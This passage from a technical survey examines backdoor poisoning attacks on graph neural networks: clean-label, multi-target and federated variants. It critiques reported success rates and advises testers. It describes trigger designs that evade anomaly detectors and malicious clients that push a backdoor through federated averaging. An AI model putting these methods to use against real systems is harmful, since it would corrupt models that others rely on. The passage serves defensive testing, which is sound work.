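On Cora, $T$ is 32. If the importances sum to 10 for the trigger nodes and 6 for the clean ones, the trigger leads by 4 and the penalty is 28. Once the lead reaches 32, the penalty is zero. Without this cap, the optimisation could push the gradients towards infinity and ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. The rest of the attack uses the two-level scheme of the dirty-label methods, with UGBA's similarity constraint to hide the trigger.

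With three-node triggers, BA-Logic's ASR was between 95% and 100% against GCN, GAT and GIN models on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points, and the ASR stayed above 79% against every defence tested. On a product network of 2.4 million nodes, the ASR reached 87%.

The main experiment used generous budgets of 100 poisoned nodes on Cora and Pubmed and 200 on the two larger graphs. Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes, an average of 387 per class, and the experiment set aside half of all nodes for testing. One hundred poisoned papers are therefore about half of those left in an average class, even if every remaining paper has a label. The results at smaller budgets are more useful to a tester. The table's last row comes from the main experiment, and all figures are ASRs in per cent.

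| Poisoned nodes | Cora: UGBA | Cora: DPGBA | Cora: BA-Logic | Pubmed: UGBA | Pubmed: DPGBA | Pubmed: BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 18 | 65 | 12 | 21 | 62 |
| 20 | 51 | 45 | 87 | 35 | 49 | 88 |
| 30 | 62 | 51 | 92 | 64 | 55 | 95 |
| 50 | 63 | 51 | 96 | 64 | 58 | 96 |
| 100 | 68 | 60 | 99 | 71 | 64 | 97 |

Poisoning ten nodes, about 0.3% of the training half of an average Pubmed class, was enough for an ASR of 62%. An outsider could plausibly poison that many.

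An outsider may not have the information needed to choose those ten nodes well. BA-Logic needs a model trained on the clean graph and its labels to select nodes, and that model is harder to build when the platform keeps its labels private. When Zhang, Ma and Dai chose the poisoned nodes at random instead, the ASR was lower and varied more between runs.

### A theorem that says nothing about Cora

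Zhang, Ma and Dai also offer a mathematical explanation of why triggers with a low important rate fail. Their Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the probability that a model $f$ assigns a triggered node $v_i$, whose true class is $y_i$, to the target class:

$$P\left(f(v_i) = y_t\right) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i \,(1-\gamma)^2\, \|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}\|_2^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of features, $\deg_i$ is the number of neighbours the node has, $\gamma$ is the important rate and $S$ is the largest size a feature value can have. The vectors $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_i}$ are the average features of classes $y_t$ and $y_i$. A smaller $\gamma$ lowers the upper bound, which would explain why unimportant triggers rarely work.

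Whether the ceiling is ever low enough to matter is easy to check. Cora has 1,433 features, so the factor in front is 2 × 1,433 = 2,866. Its average node has about four neighbours. The features record which words a paper uses and are never negative, so two class averages can differ by at most $S$ in any one feature, and their squared distance is at most $dS^2$. To make the bound as low as possible, take that maximum and set $\gamma$ to 0. The exponent is then −4/2 = −2, and the bound is

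$$2{,}866 \times e^{-2} \approx 388$$

A probability is never above 1, so an upper bound of 388 is uninformative. Even in this most favourable case, a node would need at least 16 neighbours for the bound to fall below 1. Real classes share much of their vocabulary, so their averages are much closer together and a node would need far more neighbours.

The proof has other problems. It replaces the measured important rate with the share of a node's neighbours that belong to the trigger. For one trigger node attached to a node with four neighbours, that share is one fifth, whatever the model has learned. The formula also doesn't include the training labels, so it gives dirty-label attacks the same upper bound as clean-label ones, although dirty-label attacks succeed almost every time on Cora. The last lines of the proof also drop the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$.

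None of this affects the experiments. Removing the importance penalty from BA-Logic greatly lowered its attack success rate, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is.

### Two attacks called CGBA

Two different clean-label attacks on node classifiers share the name CGBA. Both change node features and leave the edges alone, as SPEAR does.

Xing and colleagues' version needs no optimisation. It finds the target-class node with the most neighbours and copies that node's largest feature values (5% of the features) into the same positions in the poisoned nodes. With 4% poisoning, the average ASR against one architecture, ChebNet, was 88% on Cora, 99% on CiteSeer, 89% on Pubmed and 98% on Flickr. But copying random non-zero values instead of the largest ones gave an ASR of 0% on five of Flickr's seven classes.

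It is unclear whether the 4% budget is a share of the whole training set or of the target class alone. If it is a share of the whole training set, it covers five or six of the 20 labelled nodes in a Cora class and all 1,742 labelled nodes in Flickr's smallest class. If it is a share of the target class, it is less than one node on Cora.

*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CGBA, an attack that learns its trigger instead of copying it. CGBA picks target-class nodes with low confidence and few neighbours, because changing a well-connected node would disturb many others. It uses an explanation method to find the 5% of features that matter most to those nodes, and trains one fixed set of values for these features as the trigger. Training raises a surrogate model's confidence in the target class while keeping each poisoned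 node similar to its neighbours and to its original self. The attack poisoned 2% of the training nodes on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on Pubmed, and its ASR was between 94% and 100% across four architectures. Poisoning half as many nodes on Pubmed, about 69, still gave an ASR of 97%.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the poisoning. Xia and colleagues train their trigger against a surrogate model trained only on clean data. An attacker would make an adversarial example the same way, so the trigger might also work on an unpoisoned model. Xing and colleagues' trigger might too, because it consists of features already typical of the target class. Neither paper reports the ASR of its triggers on an unpoisoned model. Xing and colleagues do report that their attack was weak on most Flickr classes when they poisoned less than 2% of the data, so much of its success there must come from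 the poisoning. On Pubmed, the ASR rose much more slowly with the poisoning budget, so the trigger alone may account for more of it.

### Attacks on whole graphs

Xu and Picek's attack, the first clean-label backdoor for GNNs, simply reuses the dense random trigger of the 2021 fixed-subgraph attack and inserts it into 10% of the sampled training data. The ASR was 85–88% on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, and about 98% on NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds screened against cancer cells.

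This result was surprising because earlier work on images had found that poisoning only the target class does not work on its own. Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN recognises a graph by certain substructures and learns the trigger as another one. However, the MUTAG test set had only about 38 graphs, and fewer outside the target class, so each triggered graph changes the result by several percentage points.

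The attack did much worse when Sun and Dai (2025) reran it as a baseline in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*. With 3% poisoning, it reached an ASR of 58% on NCI1. Their clean model classified only 65% of NCI1 graphs correctly. If its errors were spread evenly between the two classes, it would put about 35% of non-target graphs in the target class without any trigger, so the backdoor may have added little more than 20 points. Sun and Dai attribute the low ASR to the trigger, which changes only edges in data where node features carry much of the information. The smaller poisoning budget is probably also part of the reason.

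Sun and Dai's attack, SCLBA, uses a type of node that occurs naturally in the data, such as a particular chemical element, as its trigger. The attacker computes the degree centrality of each node in the non-target graphs (its number of neighbours divided by the number of other nodes in the graph) and adds up these values by node type. The type with the lowest total is the least important in those graphs, so the attacker uses it as the trigger. The attacker then changes a few random nodes in each poisoned graph to this type but leaves the edges unchanged, so a detector that looks for unusual structure has nothing to find.

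With 3% of the training graphs poisoned and three nodes changed in each, SCLBA's ASR was between 99.6% and 100% on five datasets. Some of this success could be ordinary classification, because a node type that rarely appears in non-target graphs may already indicate the target class. With one changed node per graph, the ASR on NCI1 rose from 74% at 1% poisoning to almost 100% at 7%, so the poisoning clearly had an effect there. On the AIDS dataset of compounds and a set of graphs built from tweets, the ASR was already 98–99% at 1% poisoning and hardly changed at higher rates. Only a test on a clean model could show what the poisoning contributed on those two datasets.

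*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (2025) keeps Xu and Picek's random trigger and tests ways to make a model learn it better. Larger triggers raised the ASR on NCI1 but made the graphs look abnormal. The paper also tries a method used on video classifiers, which weakens the ordinary features of each poisoned example so that the trigger stands out. The attack flipped a few edges in each training graph before adding the trigger, but the model learned the flipped edges as part of the trigger. As a result, the ASR was much lower on test graphs with the trigger alone, and it recovered only when the attacker flipped edges in the test graphs as well.

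The paper's final method places the trigger's nodes far apart, starting from a node with few neighbours and repeatedly adding the node farthest from those already chosen. The trigger's influence then reaches more of the graph and interrupts more of its natural structures. The method also poisons graphs that the model has learned only weakly. It identifies them either by the model's low confidence or by how often the model classifies a graph correctly during training and later gets it wrong. In tests on NCI1, two similar sets of compounds, and ENZYMES (a set of proteins in six classes), the method had a higher ASR than existing methods, with little loss of clean accuracy.

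*Stealthy Yet Effective* introduces DPSBA, a graph-classification counterpart to DPGBA designed to evade anomaly detectors. DPSBA selects the target-class graphs classified with the lowest confidence. In each one, it finds well-connected nodes whose removal changes the prediction most and replaces them with a generated trigger. One small network generates the trigger's edges and another generates its features, and each trains against a discriminator trained to distinguish poisoned graphs from clean ones.

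The tests of DPSBA covered proteins, AIDS compounds, another set of molecules and ENZYMES, each time with the smallest class as the target. They measured the attack success rate and how well an anomaly detector could separate poisoned graphs from clean ones. DPSBA substantially lowered the anomaly scores while keeping a high success rate, so it is the natural choice for testing a pipeline that filters unusual graphs before training.

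### Which results can be compared

The table lists the five attacks above that have a stated budget and ASR, each with no defence in place.

| Attack | Task and data | Poisoned examples | Trigger size | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph (Xu and Picek) | Graphs: MUTAG, NCI1 | 10% | 20% of an average graph's nodes | 85–88%, 98% |
| CGBA (Xing and colleagues) | Nodes: Cora, CiteSeer, Pubmed, Flickr | 4% | 5% of features | 88, 99, 89, 98% |
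| CGBA (Xia and colleagues) | Nodes: Cora, CiteSeer, Pubmed | 2, 2, 1% | 5% of features | 94–100% |
| SCLBA (Sun and Dai) | Graphs: five datasets | 3% | 3 nodes | 99.6–100% |
| BA-Logic (Zhang, Ma and Dai) | Nodes: Cora, Pubmed, Flickr, OGB-arxiv | 100, 100, 200, 200 nodes | 3 nodes | 95–100% |

Most of these figures should not be ranked against each other, even where the dataset is the same. UGBA is the clearest example. Xing and colleagues and Zhang, Ma and Dai both converted it to clean labels as a baseline. With Flickr's class 0 as the target, its ASR was at least 99.8% in Xing and colleagues' paper and between 66% and 69% in Zhang, Ma and Dai's. This gap of more than 30 points is larger than most of the differences between attacks that these papers report. The two papers used different architectures, data splits and budgets, any of which could explain it.

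Results on NCI1 are also hard to compare across papers. Xu and Picek's attack scored 98% in their own test and 58% in Sun and Dai's. Zhang, Ma and Dai extended BA-Logic to graph classification and reported similar ASRs on NCI1 in two experiments, 96% and 94%, but the model's clean accuracy was 62% in the first and 80% in the second.

Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable. BA-Logic beats the converted attacks at every budget from 10 nodes up, with the same data and the same measure of success, although the authors may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. Xing and colleagues' comparison of correct and changed labels is also sound because it keeps almost everything else fixed, and it is a good design for testers to copy.

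### Setting up a clean-label test

Testing each trigger on an unpoisoned model first matters more here than in dirty-label tests, because clean-label attacks tend to pick triggers that already resemble the target class. If the unpoisoned model misclassifies most of the triggered inputs, it is vulnerable to evasion, which cleaning the training data won't fix.

The budget should be a share of the labelled examples in the target class, because the attacker can use only those. Ten examples is a sensible starting point, given BA-Logic's results with that number. Running the attack with randomly chosen examples as well as the uncertain ones is also useful, since the difference shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the labels. Every class that an attacker might want should have its own test, because an average can hide large differences between classes. Against GraphSAGE on Cora, Xing and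 colleagues' ASR ranged from 48% to 95% depending on the target class.

BA-Logic tests a node classifier against attackers who can attach new nodes, and either version of CGBA tests it against those who can edit their own attributes. For a graph classifier, SCLBA takes little compute and works wherever nodes have types, and DPSBA has public code. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests its defence on one-node, clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA because no public code could be found for two recent attacks designed for correct labels. Zhang, Ma and Dai's clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA, with three-node triggers, levelled off at around 60–70% on Cora and Pubmed, so stopping one-node versions is a much easier test for a defence than stopping BA-Logic.

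## Testing against several triggers with different target classes

Testing each target class separately means poisoning and training one model per class. A multi-target attack plants all the triggers in the same model, so the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives for each input after training. If a bank's model sorts payments into approve, hold and refuse, one trigger could get a fraudulent payment approved and another could get a competitor's payments refused. Triggers that work well alone can fail when planted in the same model, so a tester has to test them together.

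### One-to-N and N-to-one attacks

Xu and Picek described two attacks in *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023). In a one-to-N attack, one trigger can take N different values, each leading to a different target class. The trigger is a small set of node features, so setting them all to 0.2 might give class A and setting them all to 0.8 might give class B. An N-to-one attack has N triggers and one target class, and the backdoor activates only when all N triggers are present.

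Both attacks change the features and labels of randomly chosen nodes. Xu and Picek reported ASRs of up to 99.72% on node classifiers, but *Krait* (2024), a paper on backdoors in GNNs adapted through prompts, notes that N was only 2 or 4, too few to make every class a target.

The N-to-one design is harder to find by accident but easier to disable, because a filter only has to remove one part of the trigger. If a filter has an independent 30% chance of removing each part of a four-part trigger, the whole trigger survives only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. A tester should also try incomplete triggers, since a model trained only on complete ones may respond to three parts out of four.

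Papers often mix up the numbers of triggers, target classes and attackers. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which covers deep learning in general, counts triggers and targets separately. The table does the same for several attacks on GNNs and also counts the attackers.

| Attack | Triggers | Target classes | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | One | One | One |
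| GTA | A different one for each input | One | One |
| N-to-one | N, all required | One | One |
| One-to-N | One, with N values | N | One |
| BadImplant | One per target class | Several | One |
| Distributed attack on federated training | One part per malicious client | One | Several |

An "all-to-all" attack also has several target classes, but the input's true class determines the target. The attacker can therefore cause only one wrong answer for each input, whereas in a multi-target attack the attacker can choose the target class by choosing the trigger.

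### Triggers that a model cannot tell apart

With a single target class, a model only has to learn whether a trigger is present. This may be why, in the 2021 Twitter experiment, using a new random subgraph as the trigger in each graph worked about as well as using a fixed one. With several targets, the model also has to learn to tell the triggers apart, and the same weights have to store each trigger's target class alongside the original task. If the model represents two triggers similarly, their poisoned examples train the same weights to predict different classes.

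The sum of the ASRs gives a rough measure of this interference. Suppose a tester tries all $K$ triggers on the same test inputs. If the model responds identically to every trigger, each input gets the same label whichever trigger it carries, and that label can match only one target. Each input then counts as a success at most once, so the ASRs add up to at most 1. If the model can separate the triggers into $g$ groups, but can't tell apart the triggers within a group, then

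$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{ASR}_k \le g$$

When all $K$ classes are targets, a model unaffected by the triggers has an average ASR of exactly $1/K$. With seven classes, that is 14.3%, which a reader could easily mistake for a weak backdoor.

In *Attack by Yourself*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended UGBA to several targets by giving each class its own trigger generator. The table shows the extended attack's average ASR on Flickr and the sum calculated from that average.

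| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR (%) | 99.7 | 98.1 | 65.5 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 29.9 | 24.7 |
| Sum of ASRs | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The sum stops rising at two targets. The simplest explanation is that the model learned roughly two of the triggers and none of the rest, although a larger number of partly working triggers would give the same total. Only the ASR for each target could distinguish these explanations, and Li and colleagues report only averages.

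### How the poison adds up

A paper that states the poisoning rate per target can make a large attack look small. With 1,000 training graphs and a rate of 5% per target, an attack with one target poisons 50 graphs, while an attack with four targets poisons 200, a fifth of the training set.

*BadImplant* uses a slightly different rule. For each trigger, its attacker poisons 5% of the graphs in every class except the target. With $C$ classes of equal size, $K$ targets and a rate $r$, the poisoned share of the training set is

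$$K \cdot r \cdot \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

as long as no graph receives two triggers. On ten classes, the nominal 5% becomes 13.5% with three targets and 45% with ten. Few attackers outside the organisation that trains the model could poison that much. The attack also works with less, at least on graphs made from the CIFAR-10 image collection. There, a nominal rate of 1% with three targets, or 2.7% of the training set, still gave an ASR above 99.7% for every target.

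Li and colleagues instead fix the total number of poisoned examples and divide it among the targets. This design is better for testing because an attacker's access to the data doesn't grow with the number of target classes. An attacker who can place 20 examples can use all 20 for one target or five for each of four targets. Running both versions shows how much the extra targets weaken the attack.

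Dividing the poisoning budget among three targets probably doesn't explain all of UGBA's decline on Flickr. If the test used the same total of 300 nodes as the paper's main Flickr experiment, each target had about 100 poisoned nodes. In the original UGBA experiments, 80 poisoned nodes were enough to exceed 90% attack success on Flickr with one target.

### Node classifiers and triggers taken from the graph

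Attacks on several classes of a node classifier go back at least to *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022), which designs the features of a single trigger node and doesn't retrain the model on poisoned data. In *Multi-target label backdoor attacks on graph neural networks*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a trigger generator for such attacks. According to Yang and colleagues, the method first uses explanation techniques to choose the trigger locations and the nodes to poison. It then encodes the target labels as one-hot vectors, with a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else, and trains the generator together with the victim GNN in a two-level scheme.

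Li and colleagues argue that learned generators are poorly suited to this task because they are small networks with little knowledge of how different subgraphs affect each class, and because training several at once becomes harder as classes are added. Their attack, EUMC (NeurIPS 2025), therefore starts from pieces of the graph under attack.

The attacker samples hundreds of small subgraphs around random nodes and attaches each one to a set of representative nodes. A clean model then measures how far the class probabilities move on average:

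$$\text{APS}(t) = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v_i \in V_P}\left(f_c(v_i + t) - f_c(v_i)\right)$$

Here $f_c(v_i)$ is the list of class probabilities the clean model gives node $v_i$, $v_i + t$ is the same node with subgraph $t$ attached, and $V_P$ is the set of nodes to poison. If a subgraph raises the average probability of class B from 0.10 to 0.45 and no other class gains as much, it becomes a candidate trigger for class B. EUMC drops subgraphs whose largest shift is 0.2 or less and keeps the 40 strongest for each class.

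EUMC attacks a node with whichever of the chosen class's triggers has features most similar to the node's. It connects the most similar trigger node first, then any others above a similarity threshold. The usual two-level training adjusts the whole pool of triggers, with a penalty like UGBA's for edges between dissimilar nodes. Each training step assigns every node one random target class, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of targets. Training on OGB-arxiv took 117 seconds, compared with 99 for UGBA.

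The next table gives the average ASR in per cent, with no defence, when every class is a target. Each figure is an average over three architectures.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes (per class) | Fixed trigger | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | EUMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 (14) | 14.3 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 (50) | 33.3 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 96.4 |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 (100) | 33.3 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 80.1 | 90.6 |
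| Facebook | 4 | 100 (25) | 25.0 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 (43) | 14.3 | 93.1 | 24.6 | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 (20) | 2.5 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

The fixed trigger's ASR is exactly $1/K$ on every dataset, so it had no effect on the models' predictions. EUMC has the highest ASR on five of the six datasets, but the results only partly support Li and colleagues' explanation for why generators fail. GTA also uses a learned generator, and it beat EUMC on Flickr. On OGB-arxiv, GTA's ASRs add up to 27, so the model must have distinguished at least 27 triggers. Flickr has only seven classes, so the number of classes can't be the main reason UGBA failed there. Li and colleagues suggest that generators have trouble with Flickr's uneven class sizes. They did not compare EUMC with Wang and colleagues' attack, whose generator was built for several targets.

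An average over many targets can also hide complete failures, since an ASR of 83.8% over 40 classes is possible even if the attack never works on six of them. Results varied by architecture as well. On OGB-arxiv, EUMC averaged 99% against GAT and 75% against GraphSAGE, while on Bitcoin it averaged 76% against GAT and 99% against GraphSAGE.

Clean accuracy on Bitcoin can't be used to judge how stealthy the attacks are. It is 78.3% for the clean model and for all five attacks, probably because the model assigns nearly every ordinary node to the largest class.

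Similarity pruning reduced GTA's ASR to within five points of the fixed trigger's on every dataset, while EUMC's stayed at 84% or more. EUMC's ASR also stayed above 83% with outlier detection, but this is weaker evidence because the filter in the EUMC experiments may have been less effective. UGBA kept an ASR of 87% on Cora and 63% on OGB-arxiv in the same test, although outlier detection had reduced it to 0 on both datasets in the single-target comparison from 2026.

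EUMC also selects triggers that already push a clean model towards the target class. Li and colleagues don't report the ASR on an unpoisoned model, so some of EUMC's success could come from evasion rather than the backdoor. When they assigned target classes to the subgraphs at random, the average ASR on Flickr fell from 89% to 67%. The drop suggests the initial push helps, but the ASR with random assignment varied by 35 points across architectures.

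### Graph classifiers and added trigger nodes

Earlier attacks on graph classifiers, such as the fixed subgraph of Zhang and colleagues, mostly replaced part of the graph. BadImplant keeps the original nodes and edges and attaches a new random subgraph, by default with a single edge to a random node. The trigger has 20% as many nodes as an average graph, or 10% for datasets with large graphs. If the data has node features, the trigger's features are random. The attacker relabels each poisoned graph with its trigger's target class.

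The main experiment compared added and replaced triggers on five datasets, with three targets and one architecture, GCN. CIFAR-10 and MNIST are images converted to graphs, ENZYMES contains proteins, and the two Reddit datasets contain discussions without node features. The table lists the ASR for each target in per cent and the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Replaced: ASR | Replaced: drop | Added: ASR | Added: drop |
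|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5, 21.9, 78.1 | 72.5 | 99.8, 99.9, 99.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3, 99.0, 99.5 | 0.9 | 100.0, 99.9, 99.9 | 0.8 |
| ENZYMES | 19.8, 14.0, 75.5 | 34.2 | 93.1, 89.0, 94.1 | 3.3 |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 58.5, 87.0, 57.1 | 0.9 | 99.6, 98.8, 98.7 | 0.5 |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 64.0, 82.3, 37.4 | 0.1 | 98.9, 99.3, 96.4 | 0.3 |

Adding nodes worked better than replacement on every dataset, though the difference on CIFAR-10 is negligible. With replacement, the three triggers' ASRs add up to 1.03 on MNIST and 1.09 on ENZYMES, close to the total of 1 expected from a model that couldn't tell the triggers apart. On the Reddit datasets they add up to about 2.

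Interference doesn't easily explain why clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 90.6% to 18.1%, because about 86% of the training labels were still correct and CIFAR-10 lost less than one percentage point under the same attack. A failed training run could also cause such a drop, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across runs. It also used BadImplant's settings for both attacks, so replacement might do better with settings chosen for it. The results show that replacement can fail with several targets, but it clearly didn't fail on CIFAR-10.

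In another BadImplant experiment, on CIFAR-10, all three ASRs stayed at 99.9% when every trigger was fully connected. This suggests that the model distinguishes the triggers by their random node features, because fully connected triggers of the same size have the same shape. The attack is therefore close to a one-to-N attack with feature values. The Reddit graphs have no such features, and the ASR on them depended heavily on trigger size and edge density. Testers working with such graphs should try several densities before concluding that a model is safe.

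BadImplant also reached an ASR of at least 99.7% for each of the three targets on GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN, while clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.8 points. This test used only CIFAR-10 and did not include replaced triggers, so the two methods were compared only on GCN. Increasing the number of targets from three to ten on CIFAR-10 left the average ASR at 99.9% but raised the clean accuracy drop from 0.75 to 3.13 points. The extra triggers may have used up some of the model's capacity, but the share of poisoned graphs also more than tripled, which could explain the drop just as well.

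The trigger can still be easy to see even though the original graph is preserved. An average Reddit-Multi-5k graph has 509 nodes and 595 edges. With the default settings, the trigger adds about 51 nodes and 255 edges, connected to the rest of the graph by one edge. A simple check for dense regions with a single connection might find many of these triggers.

The paper describes BadImplant as the first multi-target attack on graph classification. This appears to be correct, but only because the claim is limited to graph classification. Xu and Picek's attacks, EUMC and *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks* all target node classification, and Yang and colleagues' survey lists Wang and colleagues' attack as node-level too. BadImplant's bibliography includes EUMC but omits Wang and colleagues and Xu and Picek's 2023 work, so readers may think multi-target attacks on GNNs are newer than they are.

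### Defences that expect one target class

Many simple checks look for one class that stands out, but a multi-target attack can leave no such class. For example, a training set might have 1,000 graphs split equally into ten classes. If an attacker relabels 5% of each of the other nine classes as class A, then A grows from 100 graphs to 145, which a count of the labels would reveal. If the attacker does the same for all ten classes, each class gains 45 graphs and loses 45, so every class still has 100 graphs even though 450 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

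If a defence identifies one target class and removes only that backdoor, the other triggers still work. Repeating the defence until it finds nothing more could help, but each repetition leaves fewer poisoned examples to detect.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* includes one of the few tests of a defence against attacks with several target classes. The defence, PRAETORIAN, scores each node's suspiciousness by how predictable the node is from its surroundings and how strongly it influences its neighbours. Neither measure depends on the number of target classes. PRAETORIAN assumes a single target class only afterwards, when it uses the label shared by the most suspicious nodes to find more poisoned nodes lower in the ranking. For multi-target attacks, it groups the suspicious nodes by label and handles each group separately.

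| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, several targets | 90.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| UGBA, several targets | 96.0% | 2.2% | 81.8% | 82.9% |

PRAETORIAN found all of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA and 96% of those poisoned by UGBA. In both cases, more than 90% of the nodes it flagged were actually poisoned. These are strong results, but the paper states neither the dataset nor the number of target classes, and a test with two targets would be much easier than one with forty. The results also don't cover EUMC, the attack designed for many classes.

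To avoid reacting to noise, PRAETORIAN discards any group with fewer than five suspicious nodes, so it could miss an attack that poisons only a few nodes per class. The test may not have exposed this weakness. PRAETORIAN's standard Cora experiments use ten poisoned nodes. With three target classes, that would be three or four per class, and every group would be discarded, though such a small attack might not work anyway. EUMC's budget of 800 nodes for 40 classes on OGB-arxiv gives each class about 20 poisoned nodes, and PRAETORIAN would need to find at least a quarter of them in its first pass to keep the group.

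The BadImplant paper tested its attack against only two defences, randomised smoothing and fine-pruning, which retrains a model on clean data and removes neurons that clean data rarely activates. The average ASR stayed at around 80% or higher on all five datasets, even at defence settings that badly damaged clean accuracy. Neither defence searches the training data for poisoned graphs or assumes a single target class, so the tests can't show whether a training-data filter would catch BadImplant or whether having several targets helps it survive.

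Someone testing a defence could answer the second question by running the same attack with one target, two targets and every class as a target, keeping the total number of poisoned examples fixed. Recording how often each trigger leads to each class would show whether a low average ASR means all the triggers are weak or a few still work perfectly.

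## Testing federated training with malicious clients

A client in federated training chooses its own data and labels, so a malicious client can use any of the attacks described so far. However, the server averages its model with those of the other clients, which can weaken the backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends heavily on how much of the average the attacker controls, and that share ranges from 5% to well over half in published tests.

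### Why averaging does not remove a backdoor

The earlier toy classifier for poisoning can also show what averaging does. Its second feature is 0 throughout the ordinary data and has weight $w$. Poisoned training gave $w = 2$. A single trigger node changes the prediction for a node with 19 neighbours when $w$ exceeds 1.3.

Suppose one client trains on poisoned data and the rest train on clean data. A feature that is always 0 has no effect on the loss, so training on clean data gives an honest client no reason to change $w$, and it returns the value it received. If the malicious client always returns $w = 2$ and all $n$ clients count equally, the shared weight after $t$ rounds is

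$$w_t = 2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t\right)$$

With 5 clients, the attacker controls a fifth of the average. The shared weight is 0.4 after one round and 0.72 after two, and it passes 1.3 in the fifth round. With 100 clients, the attacker controls only a hundredth and the weight takes 105 rounds to pass 1.3, so averaging delays the backdoor without preventing it.

Real models are less favourable to the attacker, because the weights that respond to a trigger also do other work, and honest training keeps adjusting them. Suppose each honest client shrinks $w$ by a fraction $d$ in every round. With $m$ malicious clients out of $n$, the shared weight settles at

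$$w = \frac{2m}{m + (n - m)\,d}$$

For $d = 0.05$, one malicious client in 5 brings $w$ to 1.67, which is enough for the backdoor to work. One in 100 brings it to only 0.34, and the backdoor never works however long training lasts. Twenty in 100 bring it to 1.67 again, so in this model the result depends on the attackers' share of the clients rather than their number.

All of this assumes that the malicious client trains normally on poisoned data, but it could also edit the weights it sends. In the five-client example, returning $w = 10$ would bring the average to 2 in a single round. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on federated GNNs, leaves out this kind of model poisoning and tests only data poisoning. Data poisoning doesn't require tampering with the training process, so less expert attackers can do it. A test limited to it may understate what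 a client with full control of its own software could do.

### One client with the whole trigger, or several with parts

Xu and colleagues compared two attacks that use random subgraphs as triggers. In the centralised attack, a single malicious client puts the whole global trigger into its training graphs. In the distributed attack, each of several malicious clients uses only its own local trigger, and the attacker combines these local triggers at test time.

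The distributed attack had the higher ASR in almost every case. On NCI1 with a GAT model and 5 clients, its ASR was 17.54 percentage points higher with 2 malicious clients and 20.65 points higher with 3.

The comparison doesn't show whether splitting a trigger makes it stronger, because the distributed attack also used more poisoned data, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If all clients have equal amounts of data and each attacker poisons the same fraction, three attackers poison three times as many graphs as one. They also control 60% of the average instead of 20%. Either difference could produce a 20-point lead even if splitting the trigger had no effect. A fairer control would let all three clients use the whole trigger, with the total number of poisoned graphs held fixed.

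The attack was much weaker with many clients. With 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, the distributed attack on a GraphSAGE model reached an ASR of only 20.49% on TRIANGLES, a set of small synthetic graphs. The task is to count the triangles in each graph, with ten possible answers, so a model unaffected by the trigger might still put about a tenth of the graphs in the target class.

By the toy calculation, 20 attackers in 100 should be as effective as 1 in 5, so dilution alone doesn't explain such a low figure. With 100 clients, each has a twentieth of the data it would have with 5, which makes every local model noisier. TRIANGLES is also poorly suited to this test because inserting a random subgraph can create or destroy triangles, so the trigger may change the correct label as well as the model's prediction. The result is a good reason not to extrapolate from 5 clients to 100, but it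 is weak evidence that large federations are safe.

### Parts of a trigger that work alone

Xu and colleagues found that, on graphs, each local trigger had about the same ASR as the global trigger, even in the centralised attack, where the malicious client had trained only on the global trigger. In earlier experiments on images, one part of a split trigger worked much less well than the whole trigger.

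This is probably because of how GNNs process their input. An image model can learn that four marks in four particular places belong together because pixels have fixed positions, whereas the nodes of a graph have no fixed order or position. Message passing processes one small neighbourhood at a time, and the readout then pools the results, often by summing or averaging them. A piece of a dense random subgraph gives the readout the same kind of unusual signal as the whole subgraph, but less of it.

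The distributed attack is harder to disable than the N-to-one attack. A filter can stop the N-to-one attack by removing one part of the trigger, but in the distributed attack the remaining parts can still activate the backdoor. The attackers also don't need to cooperate after training, because each can use its own part. A tester should therefore measure the ASR of every local trigger as well as the combined trigger. If only the combined trigger works, removing part of it from an input may be a sufficient defence, but the results on random subgraphs suggest that this case will be unusual.

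### What changes the result with five clients

*Bkd-FedGNN* is the broadest study of what makes these attacks stronger or weaker, covering 13 datasets, three architectures and about 8,000 runs. By default, all 5 clients take part in every round, and 1 of them is malicious and poisons 10% of its data. The experiments change one setting at a time. In the node-classification tests, each client has part of a larger graph, and the parts can share nodes.

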